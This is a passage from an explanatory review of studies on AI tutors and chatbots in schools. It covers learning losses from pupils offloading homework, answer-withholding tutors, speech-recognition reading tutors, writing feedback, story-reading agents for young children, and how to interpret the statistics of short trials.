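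Note-taking is an effective way to study, and no group simply read the passages, so pupils may have learned something from the chatbot, just less than from taking notes. The result still suggests that pupils who replace notes with a chatbot are likely to learn less, but that those who use both won't necessarily.

*Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft, which sells chatbots to schools, warns that relying too much on a chatbot can impair memory.

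### Before and after ChatGPT on ALEKS

In trials, researchers give pupils a chatbot and observe them for an hour or two. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what learners do with AI when nobody gives it to them, using ten years of records from the adaptive maths platform ALEKS, covering 3.2 million interactions. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, learners spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and then did worse on text problems in supervised tests.

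The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, learners took 100 seconds on a text problem and 120 on a graph problem before ChatGPT, and 80 and 114 afterwards. Times fell by 20 seconds on text problems and 6 on graph problems. The 14-second difference is the estimated effect of being able to paste the problem into a chatbot. The shared 6-second drop could have many causes, such as a faster website or a change in who uses it.

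Comparing wordy problems with graph problems works only if results on both would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. A fall in reading skills after the pandemic could make that assumption false, because it would lower test scores on wordy problems more than on graph problems. But weaker readers would normally take longer over wordy problems, and these learners became quicker at them. Learners can also photograph a graph and ask a chatbot about it. If many did, the comparison understates AI's effect, because AI affected both kinds of problem.

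The records cannot show that any particular learner used AI, and they combine school pupils with college students. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, which the study did not examine.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues report much larger losses. They followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, with 30 months of records between September 2022 and June 2025. Pupils collected and submitted their weekly homework online, so the researchers knew how long each assignment took and its score. Schools also held monthly closed-book exams. In June 2025, pupils answered a survey about whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80 percent said they used it.

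The researchers compared pupils' results before and after they began using AI, and used pupils who never began as a comparison group. Six months after a pupil began, homework marks were 18 percent higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but monthly exam marks were 20 percent lower. The loss built up more slowly on entrance exams, reaching 24 percent for senior high school and 18 percent for college among pupils who had used AI for at least two years.

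The loss in monthly exams was 1.4 SD of pupils' average mark across all subjects. Averages vary less than marks in one subject, so this figure is not comparable with those from most trials. The loss in maths alone was 0.84 SD, still about four times the Turkish pupils' loss. Exam marks fell most in social science subjects such as politics and geography, and least in Chinese. Pupils in the top third before AI lost 24 percent and those in the bottom third 16 percent, so offloading hurt the stronger pupils more.

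Most users seem to have had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81 percent finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest pupils without AI. They had high homework marks and low exam marks. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Pupils who reported using AI for up to one hour a week lost 5 percent of their exam marks, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent.

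Several checks support the conclusion that AI lowered marks. Before the users started using AI, their scores were almost identical to those of pupils who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved together. Illness or loss of interest could lead a pupil both to use AI and to do worse in exams, but only five pupils without AI ever lost more than 20 percent in six months. The loss was about the same on county-wide exams, where all schools sat the same paper. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that these checks might partly miss the effect of parents leaving to work in other regions, as happens in some parts of China. Their children's marks often fall, and some of these children may have started using AI at the same time. Demombynes expects this to account for only a small part of the result.

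The size of the loss is harder to accept, because pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, only 5 to 6 percent of their study time, yet lost a fifth of their exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks as well.

The dates are also puzzling. The estimated loss was largest, about 25 percent, in early 2023, among pupils who said they had started using AI in autumn 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and was banned in mainland China, and Doubao, one of the tools these pupils used most, did not launch until August 2023. They therefore had few tools that could do school homework well. If they had misremembered and really started later, they should have shown no loss in early 2023. The researchers note that the early tools were limited, but do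 not explain how using them could have lowered marks by a quarter. Without an explanation, the study is better evidence that offloading homework lowers exam marks than of the size of the effect.

Half of AI users appear to hand over their homework completely after more than five months of use. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, misreads this figure and concludes that AI is harming half of all pupils, when the share of all pupils must be lower. The essay responds better to the argument that pupils need only use AI intelligently. Strömberg told its author that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month. Pupils in this county could use AI without cutting down on effort, but they rarely did so for long.

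### University students who learned more with a chatbot

The strongest result on the other side comes from an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI along with ordinary sources, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. All the students then took a short test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the topic, again without help.

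Students with access to AI scored 63.5 percent on the first test, compared with 56.3 percent for the others, a gain of 0.28 SD. But more of them broke the test rules, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.21 SD higher on that test and wrote essays that were 0.24 SD better, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

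These students had little to gain from rushing. The session lasted an hour even if they finished early, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a $100 prize draw. Most of them used the full 35 minutes. With AI, they shifted about 5 percent of that time from writing to reading and searching. The Chinese pupils, however, could finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies when study time is fixed, and that students who use AI to save time may learn less overall.

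Another trial in the Stanford review also found that chatbots helped. According to Walker and colleagues, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 undergraduates, mostly engineering students, study machine learning for three days, and those with ChatGPT learned more than those with other resources. Students who were better at questioning the chatbot and checking its replies gained the most.

Other studies of students found no gain or a loss:

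- Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later, an unusually long delay in this field.
- In a course on mathematical proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students with early access to AI help scored 2.6 points higher on homework than 78 students who had to wait. On a midterm without AI, the averages were 70.0 and 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
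- In a German trial by Henze and colleagues (2026), which Walker and colleagues summarise, 50 student teachers analysed physics data with either an AI chatbot or Excel. Those with the chatbot enjoyed the work more but did not learn significantly more.

### Whether a tutor should withhold answers

Many AI tutors, including Khanmigo, withhold answers, and the Turkish trial is the main evidence for this practice. But the NUMI and LearnLM trials showed that a tutor that keeps asking questions takes time and can annoy pupils. Pupils can also learn from a full solution if they read it.

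The clearest evidence against withholding the answer at first comes from Cao and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised by Walker and colleagues. In the study, 199 American college students recruited online worked on tasks about combining words and pictures in teaching materials, with feedback from OpenAI's GPT-5. One group immediately got the correct answer and an explanation. The other got encouragement, prompts and hints before the answer. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on the test afterwards, although the others felt more encouraged and independent, made more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

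This contradicts the Turkish result less directly than it seems to, because Cao and colleagues tested feedback on something the learner had submitted, while the Turkish pupils could ask for the answer before writing anything. The online study also used paid adults rather than teenagers at school. Still, its participants did not learn more when they put in more effort, which weakens the common assumption that extra effort brings extra learning.

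Fütterer and colleagues (2026) tested another way of making a chatbot more like a teacher. In their trial, 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. One version added prompts about why the material was useful, another added prompts about learning strategies, and the third was ordinary ChatGPT. Neither kind of prompt improved pupils' knowledge, effort or interest, and pupils who got the strategy prompts found the material less relevant.

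With about 80 pupils in each group, the margin of error on any comparison was about 0.3 SD either way, so the trial could have missed a useful gain. It also did not test withholding answers, because the prompts left the teaching content unchanged. It does show that adding advice about learning to a general chatbot does not reliably make it a good tutor. Walker and colleagues point out that the guarded tutor in Turkey had guidance on each problem written by the pupils' own teachers, which neither of these studies provided.

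A school trial could settle much of the dispute by giving two groups the same tutor, with the same solutions and notes on common mistakes, and letting it show the answer to only one group. None of the trials described here did this with school pupils. The closest is NUMI's, in which pupils who had only practice problems and worked solutions did as well a week later as those who also had the tutor.

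The case for withholding the solution is therefore strongest before a pupil has tried the problem, and there is little evidence that withholding it helps after a serious attempt.

### Whether the type of use explains the results

A common explanation for the mixed results is that AI helps learners who use it to understand and harms those who use it to produce work. Walker and colleagues favour this explanation but say the evidence does not establish it.

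The results from Middlebury fit this explanation. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sort the users by type of use. Of these, 61 percent worked with the AI, mainly asking it to explain ideas, 9 percent had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. On the day they used it, students who had the AI do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 SD worse than the no-AI group's, and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower. Students who had asked for explanations scored 0.24 SD higher than the no-AI group on that test.

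But 9 percent of about 70 users is only six or seven people. Chance could easily explain their losses a week later, though the fall in their essay ratings was too large for that. They had also chosen how to use the AI, and students who delegate an essay may already be less interested in learning the topic.

To deal with that problem, Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI. Four of them found higher scores on later tests:

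| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Notes as well as a chatbot (English pupils) | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
| Guarded tutor instead of a plain chatbot (Turkish pupils) | 0.18 SD |
| Written guidance on using AI | 0.22 SD |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD |
| A tutor with built-in support instead of ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No gain in exam scores |

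In the last experiment in the table, by Franco and colleagues (2026), guidance led learners to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise. The learners who pasted most scored below the average of those without AI. If pasting alone had caused their low scores, reducing it should have raised scores, so part of the gap probably reflects who chooses to paste. Similar self-selection may explain part of the difference in another study that Contractor and Reyes cite, in which people who asked an AI for hints did 0.29 SD better on unaided problems than people who asked for answers.

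So the type of use explains part of the split. In the two experiments with school pupils, steering them towards doing the work themselves produced a gain of 0.13 to 0.18 SD, far less than the differences between types of user suggest.

Time probably explains another part of the difference in results. Students at Middlebury learned more with AI when they had a fixed half hour, while pupils in China learned less when they could finish homework early. It may also matter whether students attempt a task before getting help. Pupils in Turkey could use the plain chatbot instead of making an attempt, whereas the feedback in Cao's study came after an attempt. The evidence on this is mixed, however. Walker and colleagues report an American study in which requiring college students to attempt a task before getting AI brought no significant gain in learning.

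The learners also had different incentives. In Turkey, practice marks counted towards final grades, so pupils could gain marks by copying. At Middlebury, answering test questions correctly increased a student's chance of winning a prize. A school that wants pupils to do their own practice could stop grading it and grade only supervised work, but none of these trials tested that.

### Three English trials planned for 2027

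On 27 November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation invited English state secondary schools to join three randomised trials of offloading, planned for spring and summer 2027.

| Run by | Pupils | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian, a research company | Year 9 (aged 13 to 14), maths homework | Google Gemini's Guided Learning mode for six weeks, or usual homework support | In-class maths assessment | Up to 51 |
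| Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation | Year 10 (aged 14 to 15), science revision | Guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Gemini, the standard mode, or no AI | Unaided test one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds, with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research | Year 9, biology | Learning with or without AI tools | Learning and retention about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

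The science trial is the closest to a repeat of the Turkish one, and it improves on it by testing pupils at least a week later. If pupils with the standard chatbot score below those without AI, and pupils with the guided mode do not, the Turkish result will have been repeated with newer models and in another country. Any school can also use the guided modes, whereas the Turkish tutor depended on notes teachers had written for every problem.

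The maths trial will be harder to interpret because many pupils in the comparison group will probably use a chatbot for homework anyway. Two thirds of teenagers already use AI for learning. The trial would then compare guided AI with whatever pupils do now, which would help a school choose a homework policy but would not show whether guided AI is better than no AI.

The biology trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. The Turkish pupils did not realise that the plain chatbot had lowered their marks. The Middlebury students who had not used AI expected it to raise their scores by 25 points, but the actual gain a week later was about 4. If pupils cannot judge how AI affects their learning, telling them to use it sensibly is unlikely to be enough.

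## Reading, writing and young children

Most of the trials so far tested maths or science with pupils who could read a question and type an answer. Children learning to read can do neither well, so software for them has to listen and speak. Reading tutors listen to a child reading aloud and help with misread words. Story-reading agents read to the child and ask questions about the story. Other tools comment on older pupils' drafts.

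### How a reading tutor listens

A reading tutor relies on speech recognition, software that matches recorded speech to words. Bai, Hubers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to read in first grade through a reading tutor*, explain how their Dutch tutor for six- and seven-year-olds handles a word:

1. The child clicks a button and reads the word on the screen aloud.
2. The speech recogniser compares the recording with the sounds that the word should contain, and gives each sound a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches.
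3. The software averages these scores. A word with an average of 73 or more counts as correct.
4. If the word falls short, the child tries again without help. If the second try also fails, the software plays the correct word and the child reads it a third and last time.

The researchers chose a threshold of 73 because it agreed best with human judgements of children's reading. Any threshold will accept some wrong readings and reject some correct ones. If an English child reads "cat" as "cap" and the three sounds score 95, 95 and 35, the average is 75, so the tutor accepts the wrong word. Another child who reads "cat" correctly in an unclear voice and scores 70 on every sound has to read it again. A higher threshold would reject "cap" but also more correct readings.

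The best-known reading tutor comes from Project LISTEN at Carnegie Mellon University. *Computer-Guided Oral Reading Versus Independent Practice* (Mostow, Nelson-Taylor and Beck, 2013) describes the 2000–01 version. It showed a story one sentence at a time and helped when the child clicked on a word, hesitated, skipped or misread a word, or reached a word that children often misread. It could say the word, sound it out, give a rhyme or explain a spelling, for example that "ph" makes an /f/ sound. The software chose at random among the kinds of help that suited the word. The tutor and the child took turns choosing stories, so weak readers could not keep rereading the same easy ones.

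This tutor accepted more than 95 percent of correctly read words but was "mediocre in detecting miscues" (misread words). Suppose a child misreads 5 words in 100, and the tutor accepts 96 percent of the correct words and catches half of the misread ones. It would flag roughly four correct words and two or three misread ones, so most of its corrections would be mistaken. *Giving Help and Praise in a Reading Tutor with Imperfect Listening*, an earlier Project LISTEN paper, discusses when a tutor that mishears like this should step in. Reading a sentence aloud to the child is a fairly safe response, because it does no harm if the child read it correctly.

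### Young voices and accents

Researchers judge speech recognisers by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports rates of 5 to 24 percent for Dutch children on clear recordings with few reading mistakes. On noisy recordings with more mistakes, which are closer to what an AI tutor would pick up in a classroom, the same models had rates of 70 to 111 percent.

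A reading tutor can check a child's speech against the text the child is supposed to read. When researchers compared transcripts with the printed text, even a speech recognition model with a 70 percent error rate was over 99 percent reliable at picking out the correct ones. A match is therefore good evidence that the child read the words correctly, but a mismatch may be an error by either the child or the software.

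Speech recognisers make more errors with children, partly because children pronounce words less consistently and partly because developers train most models on adults. The Dutch tutor's recogniser was trained only on adult speech. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) gives both reasons for the markedly higher error rates of Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on children's speech. Further training helped in the case of a reading app in Bambara, a language of Mali. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that it cut the error rate on children under ten from 56 to 29 percent. That was still well above the rate for older children, and the developers tried the app in schools only with readers aged ten or over.

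Results for preschoolers vary even more. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites a 58 percent error rate for an older system on classroom recordings of three- to five-year-olds, and rates of 15 and 18 percent for newer systems on two sets of recordings. The newer systems had error rates of 15 and 12 percent for the adults in those two sets, so the gap between children and adults can be small.

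There is much less evidence on accents. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) lists accent among the causes of speech recognition errors, along with age and background noise. A tutor trained mainly on one accent could mark a correctly read word as wrong because the child pronounces a vowel differently, and so end up correcting the child's accent.

### Trials of reading tutors

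Mostow and colleagues tested the 2000–01 tutor with 178 pupils in grades one to four at two schools in an affluent American suburb. They paired pupils in the same class who had similar reading scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to the tutor. For seven months, these pupils used it for about 20 minutes a day while the others read silently in class. The tutor group averaged 19 hours on it, including about 11 hours of reading.

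What Works Clearinghouse's *Computer-Guided Oral Reading versus Independent Practice* (2026) gives the trial its top rating for design. The tutor group scored significantly higher on a standardised reading test, whose total score is the average of four parts.

| Part of the test | Reading Tutor | Silent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading real words | 468.9 | 439.2 |
| Sounding out made-up words | 486.7 | 487.3 |
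| Understanding words | 484.9 | 482.0 |
| Understanding passages | 479.5 | 477.5 |
| Total reading score | 480.0 | 471.5 |

Nearly all of the 8.5-point lead in the total comes from reading real words, the only component with a significant difference. Pupils with the tutor also did better at spelling and at blending sounds into words. They read 63 words a minute, compared with 58 for the other pupils, but this difference was not significant. The tutor taught children to recognise more words, without clear gains in understanding what they read or in working out unfamiliar words. Silent reading is a weak comparison for children who can barely read, although some first- and second-grade teachers read aloud to their pupils instead.

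A year earlier, the same project had compared the tutor with human teachers. *Evaluation of an automated Reading Tutor that listens* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2003) followed 131 second- and third-graders for a school year. In their classrooms, 58 took turns on one computer, while 34 had daily one-to-one tutoring from certified teachers using the same stories, and 39 had only ordinary lessons. The pupils tutored by teachers gained significantly more than those using the computer only in sounding out made-up words, the skill in which the computer tutor had also failed to beat silent reading. But with only 34 pupils tutored by teachers, the study could easily have missed an advantage of 0.3 SD in the other skills. An earlier report on this comparison, *A controlled evaluation of computer- versus human-assisted oral reading* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2001), found that both kinds of tutoring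 improved third-graders' understanding of words more than ordinary lessons did.

These trials are more than 20 years old, and newer tutors have not had equally strong tests. Bai and colleagues note that there is little information on how well many commercial reading tutors work. The two trials of the platform that appears to be Amira involved too little practice to tell whether it works.

Bai and colleagues' own trial included 525 Dutch first-graders in 44 schools, but it compared two kinds of feedback and had no group without the tutor. Half of the children saw at once which words they had misread. The others only had to read those words again at the end of the exercise. After six weeks, both groups' scores rose by 22 to 29 points out of 100 between one attempt at a word and the next. Much of that rise may not reflect learning, because children reread only words with low scores, and some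 of those scores were low because of a cough or a speech-recognition error, which would rarely recur on the next attempt. Children had also just heard the word before their third attempt.

The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because the children were randomly assigned to a type of feedback. Immediate feedback worked better for words in sentences, by 3 points after the first correction and 7 after the second, but made no difference for single words. Children also read more slowly as they became more accurate. The researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

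### Feedback on writing

A reading tutor can check a child's reading against a set text, but a writing tool has no fixed text to compare with a pupil's essay. Older tools use essays marked by people to find which features, such as length, spelling and range of vocabulary, are linked to high marks, then use those features to score new essays. Newer tools send the draft, the task and the marking criteria to a large language model, which writes comments. If a pupil writes "Schools should start later because it is better for everyone", a useful comment would be "Who would benefit, and how?" The model could also write a better sentence, but a pupil who pasted it in would be offloading the writing.

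A better second draft is weak evidence of learning, and a later piece written without help is a stronger test. Walker and colleagues summarise a study of 354 American undergraduates by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which teaching assistants could use comments suggested by an AI. Students who got the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better but did not score significantly higher on a later test.

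The largest school trial took place in Brazil, where Ferman and colleagues (2021) studied about 19,000 pupils in 178 public schools for a school year. Some schools got AI feedback on pupils' essays, some got feedback from both AI and human graders, and the rest got neither. According to Walker and colleagues, AI feedback alone raised essay scores significantly. Adding human graders brought no further gain, although pupils thought the feedback was better. This suggests that the graders' time could be used elsewhere. The trial predates ChatGPT, and if the programme also led pupils to write more essays, it cannot show that the comments themselves taught them to write.

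Two German trials by Meyer and colleagues involved older pupils and newer models. In the first (2024), 459 tenth-graders wrote an argumentative essay in a 90-minute lesson. Those who got comments from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 revised more and felt more motivated than those who got no feedback, but this shows only what they did while they had the comments to help them.

The second trial (2026) gave 391 pupils in grades 10 and 11 feedback on English essays from their teachers, from GPT-4 immediately, or from GPT-4 after the same delay as the teachers' comments. The three groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or of the next piece they wrote. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for each comparison was roughly 0.24 SD, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. Pupils found the immediate comments more useful and motivating, but did not spend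 longer revising or change more of the text. Immediate GPT-4 feedback would still save teachers time if its effect on learning is the same.

Coursemojo is an American tool that works inside a school's existing English curriculum. Its AI asks pupils questions about their reading, helps them build an answer and comments on what they write. Schechter and colleagues (2025) studied it in sixth grade in two states:

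| | Tennessee | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 2,045 | 2,771 |
| Schools | 12 | 13 |
| State English test | About 8 points higher | 10.5 points higher |
| Other tests | Higher on Aimsweb, a reading test | No significant difference on MAP |

Neither study was randomised. Both compared Coursemojo pupils with similar pupils who had standard English lessons, but schools or teachers who adopt a new tool may also be improving their teaching in other ways. With so few schools, one strong English department could affect the result. The point gains are on different state scales, so their size is hard to judge without knowing the spread of scores. The lack of a gain on MAP also makes the Texas result less convincing. In Tennessee, pupils who used the tool more frequently had higher scores, but the same kind of comparison overstated Khan Academy's effect on its heaviest users.

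### Agents that ask questions about a story

Children learn more from a story when an adult stops to ask questions and responds to the answers, a method called dialogic reading. Ying Xu, then at the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues built a version for a Google Home Mini smart speaker. The speaker reads a picture book while the child looks at the pages, and stops nine times to ask a question. Six of the questions are simple, such as what the bears broke, and three take more thought, such as how the bears searched for a new seashell. The software sorts the child's answer into one of four types and plays a reply the researchers wrote for that type.

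Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to one of four groups. Either the speaker or an adult following the same script read the story, with or without the questions. After about 15 minutes of reading, the children answered questions about the story, scored out of 23. The researchers also counted the five-second pieces of session video in which the child talked about the story.

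*Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analysed the children's answers in detail. Its book, group sizes and average vocabulary scores match those of three of the four groups in the other paper, so both papers almost certainly describe the same children and count as one experiment.

| | Smart speaker | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Story score, with questions | 11.6 | 11.2 |
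| Story score, without questions | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Time pieces with talk about the story, with questions | 13 percent | 18 percent |
| Time pieces with talk about the story, without questions | 3 percent | 9 percent |
| Words per answer to a simple question | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Words per answer to a harder question | 5.8 | 7.8 |

Asking children questions about a story raised their comprehension scores by about 0.5 SD, and they understood the story about as well whether a smart speaker or an adult asked the questions. But they talked more to the adult, and their answers were longer and used more varied vocabulary, mainly on the harder questions. Their answers to the adult also stayed closer to the topic. Children answered about half of the questions correctly with either partner, and spoke slightly more clearly to the smart speaker.

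The experiment was too small to show that the speaker is as good as an adult. Across both kinds of reading, children scored 0.14 SD lower with the speaker than with an adult, with a margin of error from 0.38 SD lower to 0.10 SD higher. The adults had to follow a script, so they could not follow up an interesting answer as a parent might. The children came from middle-class areas, and the typical child's vocabulary was at the 83rd percentile for their age, so the result may not apply to children with weaker language. The test covered only the story the children had just heard.

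Xu and Mark Warschauer also put an agent into an animated science series, in which the main character talked with the child during the programme. Xu and colleagues reported that children learned science words from it.

*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 148 children from poorer families in Beijing. The chatbot's questions helped with comprehension and word learning about as much as a person's did, but the comprehension gains went to children who already had stronger language skills. The pattern may reverse with older children. *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools*, a study of 127 Chinese pupils, found that a chatbot matched trainee teachers on overall comprehension and did better on inference questions, with larger benefits for weaker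 readers.

Parents are a more realistic comparison for an AI agent than researchers following a script. In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language read an e-book with either a parent or an agent built on a large language model. The children who read with the agent understood the story better, and the two groups did about equally well on immediate and later tests of vocabulary and retelling. The children who read with a parent talked more about the story and showed more feeling. Some parents may not have spoken English well enough to ask good questions, which would favour the agent here but not in a child's first language.

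Reading with a parent and a robot together may work best. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners to four weeks of maths storybooks. Children who read with both a parent and a robot gained most in mathematical vocabulary and number skills, and kept those gains at a delayed test. Children who read with the robot alone gained less vocabulary and did not improve their number skills. However, a research assistant secretly operated the robot in the joint sessions, so their results do not show what an automatic robot could do.

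### Reading training for children with ADHD

Zhang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading*, tested a chatbot with kindergartners who had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Phonological awareness is the ability to hear and change the sounds in spoken words, such as saying what is left of a word without its first syllable. Children usually build it through repetitive drills, which are hard for children who struggle to pay attention.

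The researchers randomly assigned 165 children in one Chinese city to three groups, each with two half-hour sessions a week for eight weeks. One group practised sounds while clapping and chanting to a rhythm, another practised the same sounds without rhythm, and the third listened to stories. The chatbot, Doubao, gave all the instructions and feedback. A trained assistant operated the device and drew the child's attention back when it wandered.

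Among the 146 children who finished, the group given sounds with rhythm went from reading about 18 Chinese characters to 32. The group given sounds alone learned about 6 new characters, and the story group learned 7. Both sound groups improved more than the story group on tests of phonological awareness.

Those tests closely resembled the training, and the paper gives the same example for both: removing the first syllable from the word for "apple". The gain in reading characters is better evidence, and it suggests that rhythm helps. It does not show that AI helps, because all three groups used the chatbot and no group had a human teacher. Because an assistant was always present, the trial also does not show how these children would manage alone.

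### How little is known about children under eight

Researchers have run trials of adaptive maths platforms with six- to eight-year-olds, including Maths-Whizz in England, but very few of AI tutors built on large language models. Walker and colleagues list no study of a tool for learners in the first four grades, and the story experiments mostly lasted between one sitting and a few weeks. Some studies are very small. *AI vs. Parent*, a 2026 conference poster, reports on ten children aged three to seven who had 150 lessons at home with an AI or a parent.

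Claims about benefits for the youngest children often come from research on much older learners. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (Çeri and Yılmaz, 2026) reviews AI and early childhood, defined as birth to five, and focuses mainly on social development. Çeri and Yılmaz also describe possible gains in learning and problem-solving, but acknowledge that the evidence comes from secondary and higher education and that they extend it to under-fives by analogy.

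The children in Xu's experiment averaged just under five, so it is direct evidence for this age group, but it measured only how well they understood one story. The analogy with teenagers is also weak, because a 15-year-old can read an explanation, notice that it does not help and type a follow-up question. A four-year-old depends on software that may mishear what the child says, and talks less to it than to an adult.

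## What short trials can and cannot show

Many trials of AI tutors with older pupils, like the story experiments with young children, lasted between one sitting and a few weeks. Random assignment works just as well in a short trial as in a long one. But short trials often have few pupils and use narrow tests given soon after the practice. Researchers have measured how much some of these features change the results.

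### How small an effect a trial can detect

A small trial can easily miss a real gain. If chance splits N pupils into two equal groups, the standard error of the effect size is 2/√N SD. The standard error shows how far luck alone typically moves the gap between the groups. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If a tool's true effect were exactly that size, luck would push the measured gap below the line in half of all trials. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, which is the usual target, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

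smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 2/√N

The first Eedi and Google trial had 165 pupils. The formula gives 0.44 SD as the smallest effect that a trial of this size can reliably detect. With 1,000 pupils, it is 0.18 SD. A trial of 165 pupils would miss a gain of 0.3 SD, the benchmark for human tutoring, about half the time. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, the median in Kraft's collection of trials with standardised tests, takes about 3,100 pupils.

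Testing pupils before a trial lets researchers detect smaller effects. Much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that existed before the trial, and researchers can remove the part that pupils' starting scores predict. This multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the smallest detectable effect by 29 percent, about as much as doubling the number of pupils.

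Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils makes a trial less precise and multiplies the threshold by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The table assumes m = 25 and ρ = 0.1.

| Pupils | Randomised singly | Singly, with baseline test | By class | By class, with baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.44 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.80 SD | 0.57 SD |
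| 1,000 | 0.18 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.33 SD | 0.23 SD |
| 7,000 | 0.07 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.09 SD |

The last column assumes that the baseline test predicts differences between classes as accurately as differences between pupils. With only a handful of classes, the multiplier of 2.8 is too low, so the true thresholds are even higher.

N is the number of pupils in the two groups being compared. A trial that divides 1,000 pupils equally among four groups has 500 in each comparison and can detect an effect of 0.25 SD. The formula fits *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* only roughly, because the researchers randomised each tutoring session and so had several comparisons per pupil.

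### Tests close to the practice

Suppose a month of practice raises pupils' scores on fraction questions by 8 percentage points. On a researchers' test that contains only fractions, the gain is 8 points. On a standardised test where one question in ten is about fractions, the same learning adds 0.8 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points on both tests, the effect is 0.40 SD on the first and 0.04 SD on the second. Both figures are correct, but the first does not show how much a school's annual results would rise.

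*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 randomised trials from American schools, all of software from before large language models. The average effect was 0.48 SD on tests written by researchers and 0.20 SD on standardised tests. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 1.12 SD, and half of all the results in the review came from one reading program. But other reviews found similar gaps. Kulik and Fletcher's averages were 0.73 SD on local tests and 0.13 SD on standardised ones. A 2014 review by Ma and colleagues did not find this gap, with effects of about 0.4 SD on both kinds of test, but it also accepted studies with weaker designs.

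### Tests on the day and gains that fade

Pupils tested straight after practice can still remember the last worked example. Leite and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 SD on tests taken immediately after the programme and 0.16 SD on tests taken at the end of the school year. Forgetting probably explains only part of that difference, because end-of-year tests also tend to be broader.

It is better to test the same people twice, as Contractor and Reyes did with their undergraduates, a week apart.

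Few researchers test whether gains last. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) found a delayed test in only three of the 37 studies in *LLAMA LIMA*, a review of generative AI in maths that they update every two months. Walker and colleagues found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but no evidence on whether AI tools produce longer-term gains.

A gain can also disappear because the other pupils catch up, even if no one forgets anything. If one group learns to add fractions from an AI tutor in October and the other learns from the teacher in March, a November test will show a large gap and a June test may show none. The tutor would have brought the learning forward by five months, which helps only if pupils needed fractions before March. Similarly, the harm the plain chatbot did to Turkish pupils may have shrunk once their teachers returned to the topic.

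Even the North Carolina trial of ASSISTments, which found an effect a year after the programme ended, cannot show whether the gain shrank or grew over that year, because pupils took no state test at the end of the programme.

### Novelty

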